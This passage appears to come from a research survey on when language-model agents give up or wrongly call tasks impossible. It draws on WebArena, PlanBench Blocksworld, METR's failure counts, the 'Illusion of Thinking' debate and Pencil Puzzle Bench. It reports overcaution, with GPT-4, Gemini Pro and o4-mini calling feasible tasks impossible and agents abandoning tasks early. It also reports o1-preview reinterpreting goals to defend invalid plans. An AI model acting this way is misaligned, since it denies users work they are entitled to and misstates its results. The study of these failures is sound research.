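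*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a controlled experiment. It tested models on the same problems with and without a failed solution in the prompt, which rules out differences in difficulty. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20% with the failed solution in the prompt. The open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 78% to 42% on a number puzzle, and its new answers resembled the failed one in structure. Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not remove the effect. Stronger models lost less accuracy. GPT-5 dropped from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set of competition problems and barely changed on another.

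*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models also tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and traces this to the text of the failed call rather than the error message. Clearing the conversation removes the failed call but also the information about what went wrong, so the net benefit of a fresh start may be small. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a coding system that cleared the conversation after four failed tries solved 222 and 219 exercises in two runs, compared with 215 to 217 in three runs that kept it.

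For stronger models, one long run may be as good as several short ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten independent runs that used the same total number of tokens. The ten runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on a test of expert knowledge, but only from 67% to 70% on a software benchmark. The advantage shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks, and some of the newest did worse with ten short runs on a set of twelve mathematics problems. These models may have made good use of their earlier work in the long run, or the short runs may have been too short for such problems.

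In the long runs, the agent also sometimes gave up in effect by repeating itself. On the software benchmark, the experimenters told the model each time whether its answer was correct, yet 31% of runs ended because it kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. Only 0.3% ran out of tokens. In terms of the simple model, p had fallen almost to zero while q stayed at zero, because the agent had stopped trying anything new but never declared the task impossible.

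## Two earlier tests in which models could answer "impossible"

The software agents that kept resubmitting the same wrong answer never called their tasks impossible. Web agents in a 2023 experiment called tasks impossible too often, and the best of them did so for more than half of the feasible ones. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, also called some solvable planning problems unsolvable. Both experiments included tasks that really were impossible, so they give estimates of both h, the share of impossible tasks that a model recognises, and f, the share of feasible tasks that it wrongly calls impossible. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the rates are out of date.

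### One sentence in the WebArena prompt

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests language-model agents on working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. It has 812 tasks, such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo. Some tasks are impossible because the site lacks the necessary information or function, or because the user lacks permission. One asks for the shop's contact number, which is not on the site. The correct answer to such a task is "N/A".

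At each step, the agent saw a text version of the page and chose one action, such as clicking a link or typing into a field. It could end the run at any time with a stop action containing its answer. The software ended a run after 30 actions, or sooner if the agent kept repeating an action or produced three invalid ones in a row. If the agent stopped with "N/A", it got no second attempt.

The prompt contained a hint that began "If you believe the task is impossible to complete" and asked for "N/A" in that case. When Zhou and colleagues examined the runs, they found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. They blamed mainly the hint, so they deleted that sentence and ran the agent again. Their percentages imply that 36 of the 812 tasks were unachievable, which makes it possible to work out the counts:

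| GPT-4 | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible tasks solved (of 776) | 67 (8.63%) | 101 (13.02%) |
| Unachievable tasks recognised (of 36) | 28 (77.78%) | 16 (44.44%) |
| Overall success (of 812) | 95 (11.70%) | 117 (14.41%) |
| Feasible tasks called impossible | about 426 (54.9%) | no figure published |

Without the hint, GPT-4 solved 34 more feasible tasks and recognised 12 fewer unachievable ones. Chance would not often produce a gain that large on feasible tasks. GPT-4 still recognised 16 unachievable tasks without being prompted to look for them, and explained why they could not be done. GPT-3.5, an older model, recognised only three without the hint. It tended to invent an answer, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps.

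### Threshold or discrimination?

With the hint, GPT-4 called 78% of the unachievable tasks impossible, but also 55% of the feasible ones. The gap is too wide to be luck, so GPT-4 could tell the two apart to some extent. Its "impossible" verdicts were still nearly useless, because only 28 of roughly 454 were correct, or 6%. If a program had called tasks impossible at random, 4.4% of those verdicts would have been correct.

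Deleting the hint clearly raised GPT-4's threshold for calling a task impossible. Whether its discrimination changed too depends on f without the hint, which Zhou and colleagues do not give. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, can at least show what a change of threshold alone would have done. Suppose that each task has a score for how impossible it looks to the model, and that the model answers "N/A" when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of feasible and unachievable tasks follow two bell curves of equal width. GPT-4's rates with the hint then put the centres of the curves

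z(0.778) − z(0.549) ≈ 0.76 − 0.12 = 0.64

standard deviations apart, where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If the curves stayed where they were and the threshold rose until h was 44%, f would fall to about 22%. GPT-4's discrimination improved only if it gave up on fewer feasible tasks than that. The estimate is rough, since h rests on just 36 tasks.

The hint did not affect people in the same way. Five computer science students attempted 170 of the tasks with largely the same guidelines. They completed 77% of the feasible tasks and recognised every unachievable one, although there were only seven of these, judging by the percentages.

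### What the false claims cost

GPT-4 called about 426 feasible tasks impossible, but it solved only 34 more feasible tasks without the hint. If all the extra solutions came from tasks it had called impossible, it could solve only about 8% of those. It solved 67 (19%) of the 350 feasible tasks that it did not call impossible. This suggests that the feasible tasks GPT-4 called impossible tended to be ones it could not solve.

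False claims therefore reduced GPT-4's success rate relatively little, because it would have failed at most of the abandoned tasks anyway. In the Blocksworld experiment of Göbel and colleagues, by contrast, direct planning solved four of the six problems on which the agent gave up. The same value of f reduces a stronger model's success rate more. If an agent could solve 80% of the feasible tasks but gave up on 55% of them at random, its success rate would fall by 44 percentage points.

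The scoring also hid some of the damage. A program that answered "N/A" to every task would score 4.4% on WebArena, close to the 5.05% scored by Google's text-bison-001. The hint raised GPT-3.5's overall score from 6.16% to 8.75%, but nearly all of that gain came from the 36 unachievable tasks. The model recognised 21 of these with the hint and three without. Its success on feasible tasks hardly changed.

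### The same hint with other models

Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini Pro and with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The group included two of WebArena's authors. With the hint, Gemini Pro called 80.6% of all tasks unachievable and GPT-3.5 Turbo 47.7%. Combining these figures with the success rates gives approximate values of h and f:

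| Model, with the hint | Unachievable tasks recognised (h) | Feasible tasks called impossible (f) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 60% | about 47% |
| Gemini Pro | about 85% | about 80% |

Gemini Pro recognised the most unachievable tasks only because it called almost everything impossible. It did so at such similar rates for feasible and unachievable tasks that its verdicts contained almost no information. It also gave up quickly. More than half of its runs took fewer than ten steps, while most runs by the OpenAI models took between 10 and 30. Without the hint, its success on feasible tasks rose from 3.5% to 4.8%.

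The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is weaker as a replication. The model's success rates on feasible tasks match those of Zhou and colleagues to two decimal places, both with and without the hint, so Akter and colleagues may have reused some of the earlier runs. They also tested the newer GPT-4 Turbo, but only without the hint, and it solved 14.2% of the feasible tasks, slightly more than GPT-4 had.

Researchers have since checked WebArena's tasks and reference answers and released a corrected version, WebArena-Verified, with stricter automatic scoring. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports success scores on this version, both overall and for each type of website. These scores do not measure how often an agent wrongly gives up, because a false "N/A" counts as a failure like any other wrong answer.

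### Unsolvable Blocksworld problems for o1-preview

PlanBench is a set of planning problems and tools for testing language models. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) used it to test o1-preview soon after the model's release. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, o1-preview solved 97.8%, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. Because o1-preview had launched with a claim that it could now identify unsolvable problems, the group tested that too.

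They made 100 of the solvable problems impossible by adding one condition to each goal, which required some block x to be on some block y. In one of their examples, four blocks stand in a tower, and the goal requires D to be on C and C to be on D. Like the circular tower described earlier, this goal contradicts itself, so recognizing that it is impossible doesn't require searching for a plan.

The group also tested a version of Blocksworld in which random strings replaced the names of the actions and conditions. The word "on", for instance, became a string of 16 letters and digits. The rules stayed the same, so the renaming did not change which problems were solvable. But it made the problems much harder for o1-preview, whose success rate on the solvable ones fell to 37.3%.

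| o1-preview's answers | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable problem, correctly called unsolvable | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable problem, empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable problem, full but invalid plan | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable problem, wrongly called unsolvable | 0% | 11.5% |

Earlier models almost never called any problem unsolvable, so their h and f were both generally 0%. Those figures don't distinguish between models that missed the contradictions and models that noticed them but wrote a plan anyway.

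With ordinary names, o1-preview could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but it had a very high threshold for calling a problem unsolvable. All of its claims of unsolvability were correct, yet it missed nearly three quarters of the unsolvable problems. With random strings as names, h fell and f rose. A change of threshold alone cannot explain this, so the renaming must have made o1-preview worse at telling the problems apart. The remaining gap between h (16%) and f (11.5%) is small enough to be due to chance. Across all 700 renamed problems, 16 claims of unsolvability were correct and about 69 were false.

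The false claims appeared only where o1-preview also had great trouble finding plans. This pattern resembles GPT-4's behaviour on WebArena and would be expected if o1-preview treated its own failure to find a plan as evidence that none existed. But o1-preview could also have misread the renamed rules and reasoned correctly from that misreading that the goal was unreachable. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because OpenAI did not let outsiders see o1-preview's full reasoning.

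### How the wording affected o1-preview's answers

The test probably understates how often o1-preview detected the contradictions. The prompt asked for only a sequence of actions, so a response that followed it strictly could not state that no plan existed. Some of the empty plans may have indicated this, but Valmeekam and colleagues counted them as wrong because an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds. If every empty plan meant "no plan exists", h would be 46% with ordinary names and 21% with random strings. A fair comparison would then also have to count any empty plans for solvable problems as claims that no plan exists.

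The two versions differed in more than the names. According to the published results, only the prompt for the renamed problems included a worked example. The printed prompts also suggest that the ordinary solvable problems were in English, while the unsolvable ones were in PDDL. If so, the 27% and the 0% come from different kinds of prompt.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the reason for using PDDL. When o1-preview wrote a plan for an impossible goal, it sometimes defended the plan by changing what the goal meant. In one case it counted a condition as satisfied because it had been true during the plan, though not at the end. In another, it treated A as being on C because A was on B and B was on C. PDDL's formal definitions rule out both readings. Such answers are missed infeasibilities, but they show that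 a model can come across the obstacle and then reinterpret the goal to get around it.

### What a retry does with a false claim

o1-preview made each of its false claims of impossibility in a single answer, without tools or an agentic loop, so a model can make this error without acting step by step. In a test that allows only one answer, a false claim lowers the score as much as an invalid plan does.

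Valmeekam and colleagues also let models make repeated attempts, with an external verifier checking each answer. If the plan was invalid, the model received an error message, typically naming the first action that failed and the precondition it lacked, and tried again, up to ten times. On 110 larger Blocksworld problems, with 6 to 20 blocks, o1-preview's success rate rose from about 24% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and the cost rose from $52 to $139. Because o1-preview eventually solved all but two of these problems, at most two could have ended with it wrongly calling the problem unsolvable.

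The group did not run this loop on the unsolvable problems or on the renamed ones, where the false claims appeared. The error messages they printed for Blocksworld also fit a faulty plan better than a claim that no plan exists. Presumably such a claim would lead to another attempt, as in direct planning with retry.

A retry loop of this kind protects against false claims of unsolvability only by ignoring all such claims, including correct ones. If a goal required C on D and D on C, the loop would keep asking for a plan until the attempts ran out, even if the model had pointed out the contradiction in its first answer.

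### Later planning tests

Newer models are much better at finding plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the best could compete with classical planners. A model that finds more plans has fewer occasions to mistake its own failure for proof that no plan exists, but its success on solvable problems does not show whether it would recognise an unsolvable one.

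Renaming does not always lead models to claim falsely that a problem is impossible. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, on 40 solvable Blocksworld problems, replacing a growing share of the names with meaningless ones. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. It attempted a plan every time, and its extra failures were malformed or forbidden actions. At o1-preview's false-claim rate of 11.5%, it would have called four or five of the 40 fully renamed problems impossible.

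Qwen 2.5-72B thus behaved like the models before o1-preview. The prompt again asked only for actions, and all the problems were solvable.

Models given an explicit option to answer "unsolvable" do not always misuse it. The models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues almost never did, but GPT-4 wrongly used a similar option on more than half of the feasible WebArena tasks. The tasks, models and prompts all differed, so the reason for the contrast is unclear. It may be that a web agent that cannot find a piece of information has some reason to suspect that the site lacks it, whereas a planning problem states all the relevant facts from the start.

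### Failures that look like giving up

Other evaluations record that agents stop too early without asking whether they thought the task was impossible. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sorted failed runs by hand for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It took random samples of failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, the successor to o1-preview:

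| Type of failure | GPT-4 (31 failures) | o1 (32 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Premature task abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

METR classed half of o1's failures as premature abandonment, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. But it used this label when an agent broke off and submitted a nonsensical answer, or submitted a solution without checking it, often before looking at all the relevant code or information. An agent that submits an unchecked solution may well believe it has finished, which is a different error from wrongly claiming that a problem is unsolvable.

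The figures also don't show that o1 abandoned tasks more often overall. They are shares of failures, and o1 failed less often and on harder tasks. The two models also ran in different agent software. With samples this small, the rise from 8 to 16 is only borderline evidence of a real difference, though the fall in repeated actions from 12 to 2 is much clearer.

METR's human contractors sometimes gave up too. Their pay included bonuses for completing tasks and for doing so quickly, so it was worthwhile to guess or abandon a hard task and move on to one likely to earn them more.

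*iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, has a separate category for giving up, but this category also depends on the outcome. When an agent stops before its limit of 50 steps, the benchmark labels the run "stopped prematurely" if the agent earned at least 0.67 of the available score and "gave up" if it earned less. GPT-5.4 found the fare and arrival time for a ride but stopped after eight steps without pressing the final button to request it. It scored 0.80, which counted as a premature stop. Claude Opus left a task about planning a game day after 44 steps with a score of 0.65, which counted as giving up. With a score of 0.67, the same decision would have counted as a premature stop, regardless of the reason the agent gave.

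## Puzzles where the single answer gives up and the loop does better

In the Blocksworld experiment, the model gave up only when it worked in a loop. On other puzzles, models instead appear to give up while writing a single answer, and they do much better when they can act and check the result. The evidence that the loop helps is fairly good, but the evidence that models give up without it is weaker, because it comes mostly from how much they wrote and very little from what they said about the puzzle.

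### Less reasoning on larger puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger one step at a time. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under a rule about who may be together. The other two were a version of Blocksworld and a game of swapping red and blue checkers.

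The models had to write out every move in one answer, without tools, and a simulator then checked the moves. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight.

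The reasoning at first grew longer as the puzzles grew larger, but near the size where accuracy collapsed it began to shorten, even though most answers were still far below the token limit. The drop in length was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This looks a little like an early exit inside a single answer, but the models in this analysis still submitted moves. Shojaee and colleagues kept only answers in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so an answer that only called the puzzle impossible would presumably have been excluded. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate how often the models falsely called a puzzle unsolvable.

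### Why six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three

The first version of the paper also included puzzles that really were impossible. In River Crossing, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat cannot cross empty. For four or more pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, gives the smallest boat that works for each number of pairs:

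| Pairs | Smallest boat that works |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 2 people |
| 4 or 5 | 3 people |
| 6 or more | 4 people |

The difficulty is in dividing the agents between the banks. If there are agents on both banks, every actor is with at least one agent and so needs their own agent there too, which means both banks must hold only complete pairs. *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) points out that with a boat of three and many pairs on both banks, the only legal crossing takes one pair over and the only legal return brings one pair back.

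With six pairs, the agents have to divide at some point, because the boat cannot take all six of them at once. At most three agents fit in the boat, so at most three complete pairs end up on the far bank. Someone then has to bring the boat back. If all the agents there return, they undo their progress. Otherwise one pair returns, leaving at most two pairs on the far bank and at least four on the near one. The four agents on the near bank cannot all leave together in a boat for three, so the next crossing again takes one pair, and the far bank never has more than three. The positions that the group can reach form an unsolvability certificate, because they include the start, exclude the goal, and no move leads out of them.

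With five pairs, only three agents are left on the near bank at the same stage, so they can cross together and the puzzle is solvable. A boat that holds four makes the puzzle easy for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross and one returns, repeating until everyone is over, which takes 2n − 3 crossings for n pairs.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, noticed that Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are unsolvable. Every model was certain to score zero on these puzzles, so the zeros were not evidence of poor reasoning. Lawsen adds that models received zeros for correctly recognising unsolvable problems, but gives no example of a model that did so. A model that submitted a faulty plan did make an error, because it failed to notice that the puzzle was unsolvable, but it got the same zero as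 a model that noticed would have. The experiment accidentally included the kind of problem needed to measure how well models detect impossibility, but nobody recorded whether they did.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases from the revised paper. They reply that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 crossings, and that the first illegal move came as early as the fourth move. The impossible cases therefore explain some of the recorded failures but not the whole collapse.

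### Rival explanations of the collapse

Shojaee and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a limit on the models' reasoning. Their best evidence is that the models still failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt contained an algorithm for solving the puzzle. The models also went wrong early, typically making their first illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves in the eight-disk puzzle.

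Lawsen argues that the models cut their answers short because they expected them to become too long. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from only a few trials. These models could state the method even when they could not, or would not, write out all 32,767 moves.

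The token limit does not explain why the models collapsed at the number of disks they did. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, and the list for eight disks takes only about 2,600. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. That might explain why a model would leave a list unfinished, but not why it would make an illegal move near the beginning.

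A third explanation for the shorter reasoning is that the models somehow detected that the task was hopeless and gave up. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) compares this to a person sensibly declining to plan thousands of moves in their head.

Compounding errors would cause part of the fall in accuracy even if none of these explanations applied. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes L moves with probability p^L. In Tower of Hanoi, each added disk roughly doubles L, so accuracy drops steeply even if the error rate per move stays constant. With p at 99.8%, the success rate would be 94% for five disks, 60% for eight, 13% for ten and under 2% for eleven.

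Shojaee and colleagues measured an even steeper collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles but almost none of the eight-disk ones. If its error rate per move had stayed the same, it would have solved a good share of the eight-disk puzzles, so its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzle. It may have lost track of a more complicated position or worked less carefully, but the accuracy figures are not enough to tell which.

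### A few moves at a time

One way to test Lawsen's explanation is to make every answer short. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest reasoning model at the time. They asked it for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks.

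Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. Because no single answer had to be long, an expected output limit cannot be the whole explanation. But the risk of error still accumulated with each move, since one mistake ended the trial. To finish 255 moves even half the time, a model needs a 99.7% chance of getting each one right. With only ten trials, even ten failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

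In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns. Each received the other's latest moves, worked out the current position from them, and proposed the next few. This setup did worse and began to have trouble at four disks, where the shortest solution has 15 moves. In most trials the two copies made no illegal moves, but they went back and forth between the same positions without finishing or giving up.

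Every move in Tower of Hanoi can be reversed, so, as in Blocksworld, the player can always reach the goal but can also keep making legal moves forever. The two copies got no outside signal that they were returning to earlier positions. Their failure was the opposite of quitting early, and resembled that of the software agents that kept resubmitting the same wrong answer. Acting in turns does not by itself make a model more likely to quit or to succeed.

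Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated River Crossing with solvable cases only. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes about 200 crossings, but did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three. It could evidently produce a long solution when the steps followed a simple repeating pattern, so the size of a puzzle is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

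### What a token count can show

In the trials with one copy of Gemini, total token use fell sharply once the puzzle had eight or more disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues warn that this total depends on when the first mistake happens, because a trial that fails at the first request uses few tokens however hard the puzzle is. They therefore prefer the average per request, which also fell. They take this as a sign that the model implicitly recognised the task as infeasible.

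They then interpret the two-copy trials by the same rule. Token use stayed high in those trials while the copies failed, and the group concludes that the copies must have judged the puzzle solvable. But the rule fits any result if low token use is taken as evidence that a model judged a puzzle unsolvable and high use as evidence of the opposite. The argument needs separate evidence of what the model judged, and neither token count provides it.

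Reasoning can also get shorter for more ordinary reasons that don't involve estimating the chance of success. A model may reproduce the known method for a familiar puzzle and go straight to writing out the moves. It may settle early on a wrong answer and stop reasoning. Training may also have taught it to write at moderate length and included few examples of puzzles this large.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in the Apple tests, it often fixed on an early wrong solution and then used up much of its remaining budget. This fits poorly with a judgement that the puzzle was hopeless, which would have given the model a reason to stop.

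River Crossing offers a better test, which none of these groups ran. Six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three but can easily cross in one that holds four, and the two prompts differ by one number. If a model could recognise impossible tasks, its reasoning or its final answer should differ between the two cases. An experimenter could also ask the model to estimate its chance of success before it begins, and see whether low estimates predict short reasoning.

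A later study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%, beyond a certain puzzle size. One of its failure categories is reasoning that ends too early, but this category doesn't identify why the model stopped. The model may have judged its answer complete, kept it brief or given up.

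### A false claim in text and a solution with tools

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer gave River Crossing to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, without letting it use tools. It found valid plans only for the most trivial cases, and it sometimes confidently called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". Their example of a puzzle it could not solve has five pairs and a boat that holds three.

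These are false unsolvability claims in the full sense, and the model made them without an agentic loop. Khan and colleagues think that o4-mini mistook its inability to track the search for a property of the puzzle. That is plausible and would match o1-preview's false claims about renamed Blocksworld problems. Five pairs is also the most that a three-person boat can carry across, so a model that recalled the known result imprecisely could easily place the limit one pair too low.

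With access to Python, o4-mini solved the following cases:

| Pairs | Boat | o4-mini with Python | GPT-4o with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 people | Solved | Solved |
| 3 | 3 people | Solved | Solved |
| 4 | 3 people | Solved | Solved |
| 5 | 3 people | Solved | Solved |
| 20 | 4 people | Solved | Failed |

On the smaller puzzles, both models typically wrote a breadth-first search, a program that explores all positions one crossing away from the start, then all those two crossings away, and so on. With five pairs there are at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 arrangements of ten people and a boat, so the search takes almost no time. With 20 pairs the limit is over two trillion, and both models looked for a shortcut. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without long reasoning, wrote a faulty plan and submitted it. o4-mini also wrote a faulty plan at first, but it ran a simulation that showed the plan failing, then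 switched to a method that moved people in pairs.

The evidence for the change from a false "impossible" to a valid plan consists of a few chat records, with no count of trials. The comparison also changes two things at once, because Python let o4-mini both test its plans in a loop and hand the search to an ordinary program. On the smaller puzzles, handing off the search may account for the whole improvement. Only the case with 20 pairs clearly shows o4-mini using a failed test to correct itself.

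A search program could also prove that a puzzle is impossible, such as getting six pairs across a river in a boat that holds three. Khan and colleagues did not test an unsolvable puzzle, so they do not show whether o4-mini would have run such a search before answering.

### Pencil puzzles with a detailed checker

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) is a larger comparison of single answers and loops. Pencil puzzles are logic puzzles on a grid, such as Sudoku. The benchmark has 300 of them in 20 varieties, and a solver program confirmed that each has exactly one solution. In the direct mode, a model writes all its moves in one answer and gets no second attempt. In the agentic mode, it can make moves, see the board, check it against the rules and start over.

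The headline scores compare different sets of puzzles. The direct scores cover all 300, but most models attempted only 30 puzzles, from four varieties, in the loop. Three of the strongest also attempted a set covering all 20 varieties, for a total of 84. Waugh also gives direct scores on the same puzzles, which make a fairer comparison:

| Model | Direct, all 300 | Direct, same puzzles as the loop | Agentic loop | Loop runs lost to technical errors |
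|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0.3% | 0% of 30 | 30.0% (9 of 30) | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | 27.0% | 20.2% of 84 | 56.0% (47 of 84) | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.3% | 28.6% of 84 | 33.3% (28 of 84) | 33 |

The first two gains are unlikely to be luck. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved nine of the 30 puzzles in the loop and none directly. If the two modes were equally good, the chance of all nine differences favouring the loop would be 1 in 512. For GPT-5.2, the chance of so large a gain would be less than 1 in 1,000.

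Technical errors, such as timeouts, count as failures, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved nine of the ten runs that did not crash, but 90% is not a reliable estimate of its ability because long runs on hard puzzles may crash more often. A version of Opus 4.6 with a longer context window had no such errors. It solved none of the 300 puzzles directly and 11 of 30 in the loop, which is evidence that the gain is real.

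### What the checker tells the agent

The checker identifies the rule that the current board breaks and marks the cells involved. If an agent puts a second 7 in a row of a Sudoku, the checker reports a duplicate number in that row. At least one of the two 7s must be wrong, so the agent can recheck those two cells. The checker does not measure how close the board is to the solution. A misplaced 7 that duplicates no other 7 breaks no rule at first, and may lead to a contradiction only many moves later.

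The prompt and the surrounding software also discourage giving up. The agent's instructions, unlike the direct prompt, describe the puzzle as "known to be solvable". If the agent replies with text before finishing, the software sends "Not done yet, keep going!!" and the run continues. The description of the reset tool recommends starting over instead of giving up. The agent can still quit, but only by calling a separate tool.

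A passing remark that the puzzle is impossible therefore cannot end a run, much as it could not end a direct run in the Blocksworld experiment. Every puzzle has a solution, so calling the tool for giving up would always be a mistake. Waugh does not report how often agents called it, and the published scores group any such runs with other wrong answers.

### Why the loop gained more than in Blocksworld

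In the Blocksworld experiment of Göbel and colleagues, the loop solved only three more problems out of 102 than direct planning. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast:

| | Blocksworld | Pencil Puzzle Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mode | Repeated attempts until a validator accepts one | One attempt |
| Feedback after a legal but unhelpful move | New state, with no sign of an error | Broken rule and cells, if the move causes a contradiction |
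| Length of an agentic run | At most 3 minutes | Median of 17 minutes, up to 14.3 hours |
| Early reply without a solution | Apparently could end the run | Software tells the agent to continue |
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 models, including much stronger ones |

Göbel and colleagues compared the loop with a direct mode that could still succeed after a dozen failed attempts, while Waugh compared it with a single attempt. Some of the loop's advantage in Pencil Puzzle Bench may come from having more chances.

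Waugh did not test direct retries at the same total cost as an agentic run, but the recorded costs allow a rough estimate of how they would do. An agentic run by GPT-5.2 cost $9.74 on average and a direct attempt $3.76, so about 2.6 attempts could be made for the price of one run. At a success rate of 20.2%, 2.6 independent attempts would solve at most 44% of the puzzles, compared with the loop's 56%. However, the recorded costs leave out some spending on runs that crashed, so the true gap may be smaller or even absent. For Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, one agentic run cost as much as about 200 direct attempts. If each attempt had a 1-in-300 chance on every puzzle, 200 attempts would solve about half of them. The real figure would probably be much lower, because the model's single direct success was more likely to be on an easy puzzle than a typical one.

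The feedback in pencil puzzles is more useful for correcting mistakes than the feedback from the Blocksworld simulator, which reported only illegal moves. Whether a pencil puzzle is solved also depends only on the final board, not on the order of the moves. The agent can often correct one cell without changing the rest, whereas a Blocksworld agent that finds a wrong block at the bottom of a tower has to take the whole tower apart.

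Good feedback helped only when the model could use it. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, solved one of 300 puzzles directly, as many as Opus 4.6 did without extended thinking. In the loop, with the same tools and checker, Opus 4.5 solved one of 30 and Opus 4.6 solved nine. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 30 with reasoning off and 11 at its second-highest effort setting. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same generation as Opus 4.5, might therefore have gained little from a more informative simulator in the Blocksworld experiment.

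## Eighteen hundred validated runs in which models almost never gave up

The pencil puzzles all had solutions, so they could not test whether agents recognise impossible tasks, and Waugh did not report how often agents quit. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured both in a study published in October 2026. It covers 1,800 runs on 50 planning tasks, ten of them unsolvable, with a validator checking every action. The models failed to recognise most of the unsolvable tasks but almost never gave up on a solvable one. This seems to conflict with the six early exits in the Blocksworld experiment, but the two experiments differ in many ways.

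### Fifty tasks in plain English

Each task has a PDDL model behind it, but the tested language models read English descriptions instead and never saw the PDDL. GPT-5 wrote the offline descriptions from the PDDL files, and the group checked them by hand. Its instructions banned hints, including the phrase "This is impossible".

The tasks come from five domains, each with eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. Three are old: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and Logistics (trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages). The group wrote the other two, LoadBalancing (assigning internet traffic to servers) and Hospital (assigning patients to beds). In the old domains, they replaced object names with random identifiers to make it harder for models to recall published plans. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks have between 2 and 63 actions.

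The group made each unsolvable task by changing a small detail of a solvable one. In Logistics, for instance, they removed the only truck in the destination city, and in Blocksworld they asked for a circular tower.

They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite from Google, none of which is a reasoning model. They chose these models because the prompting methods under test predate reasoning models. By October 2026 all four were far behind the best models, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

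### A whole plan or one action at a time

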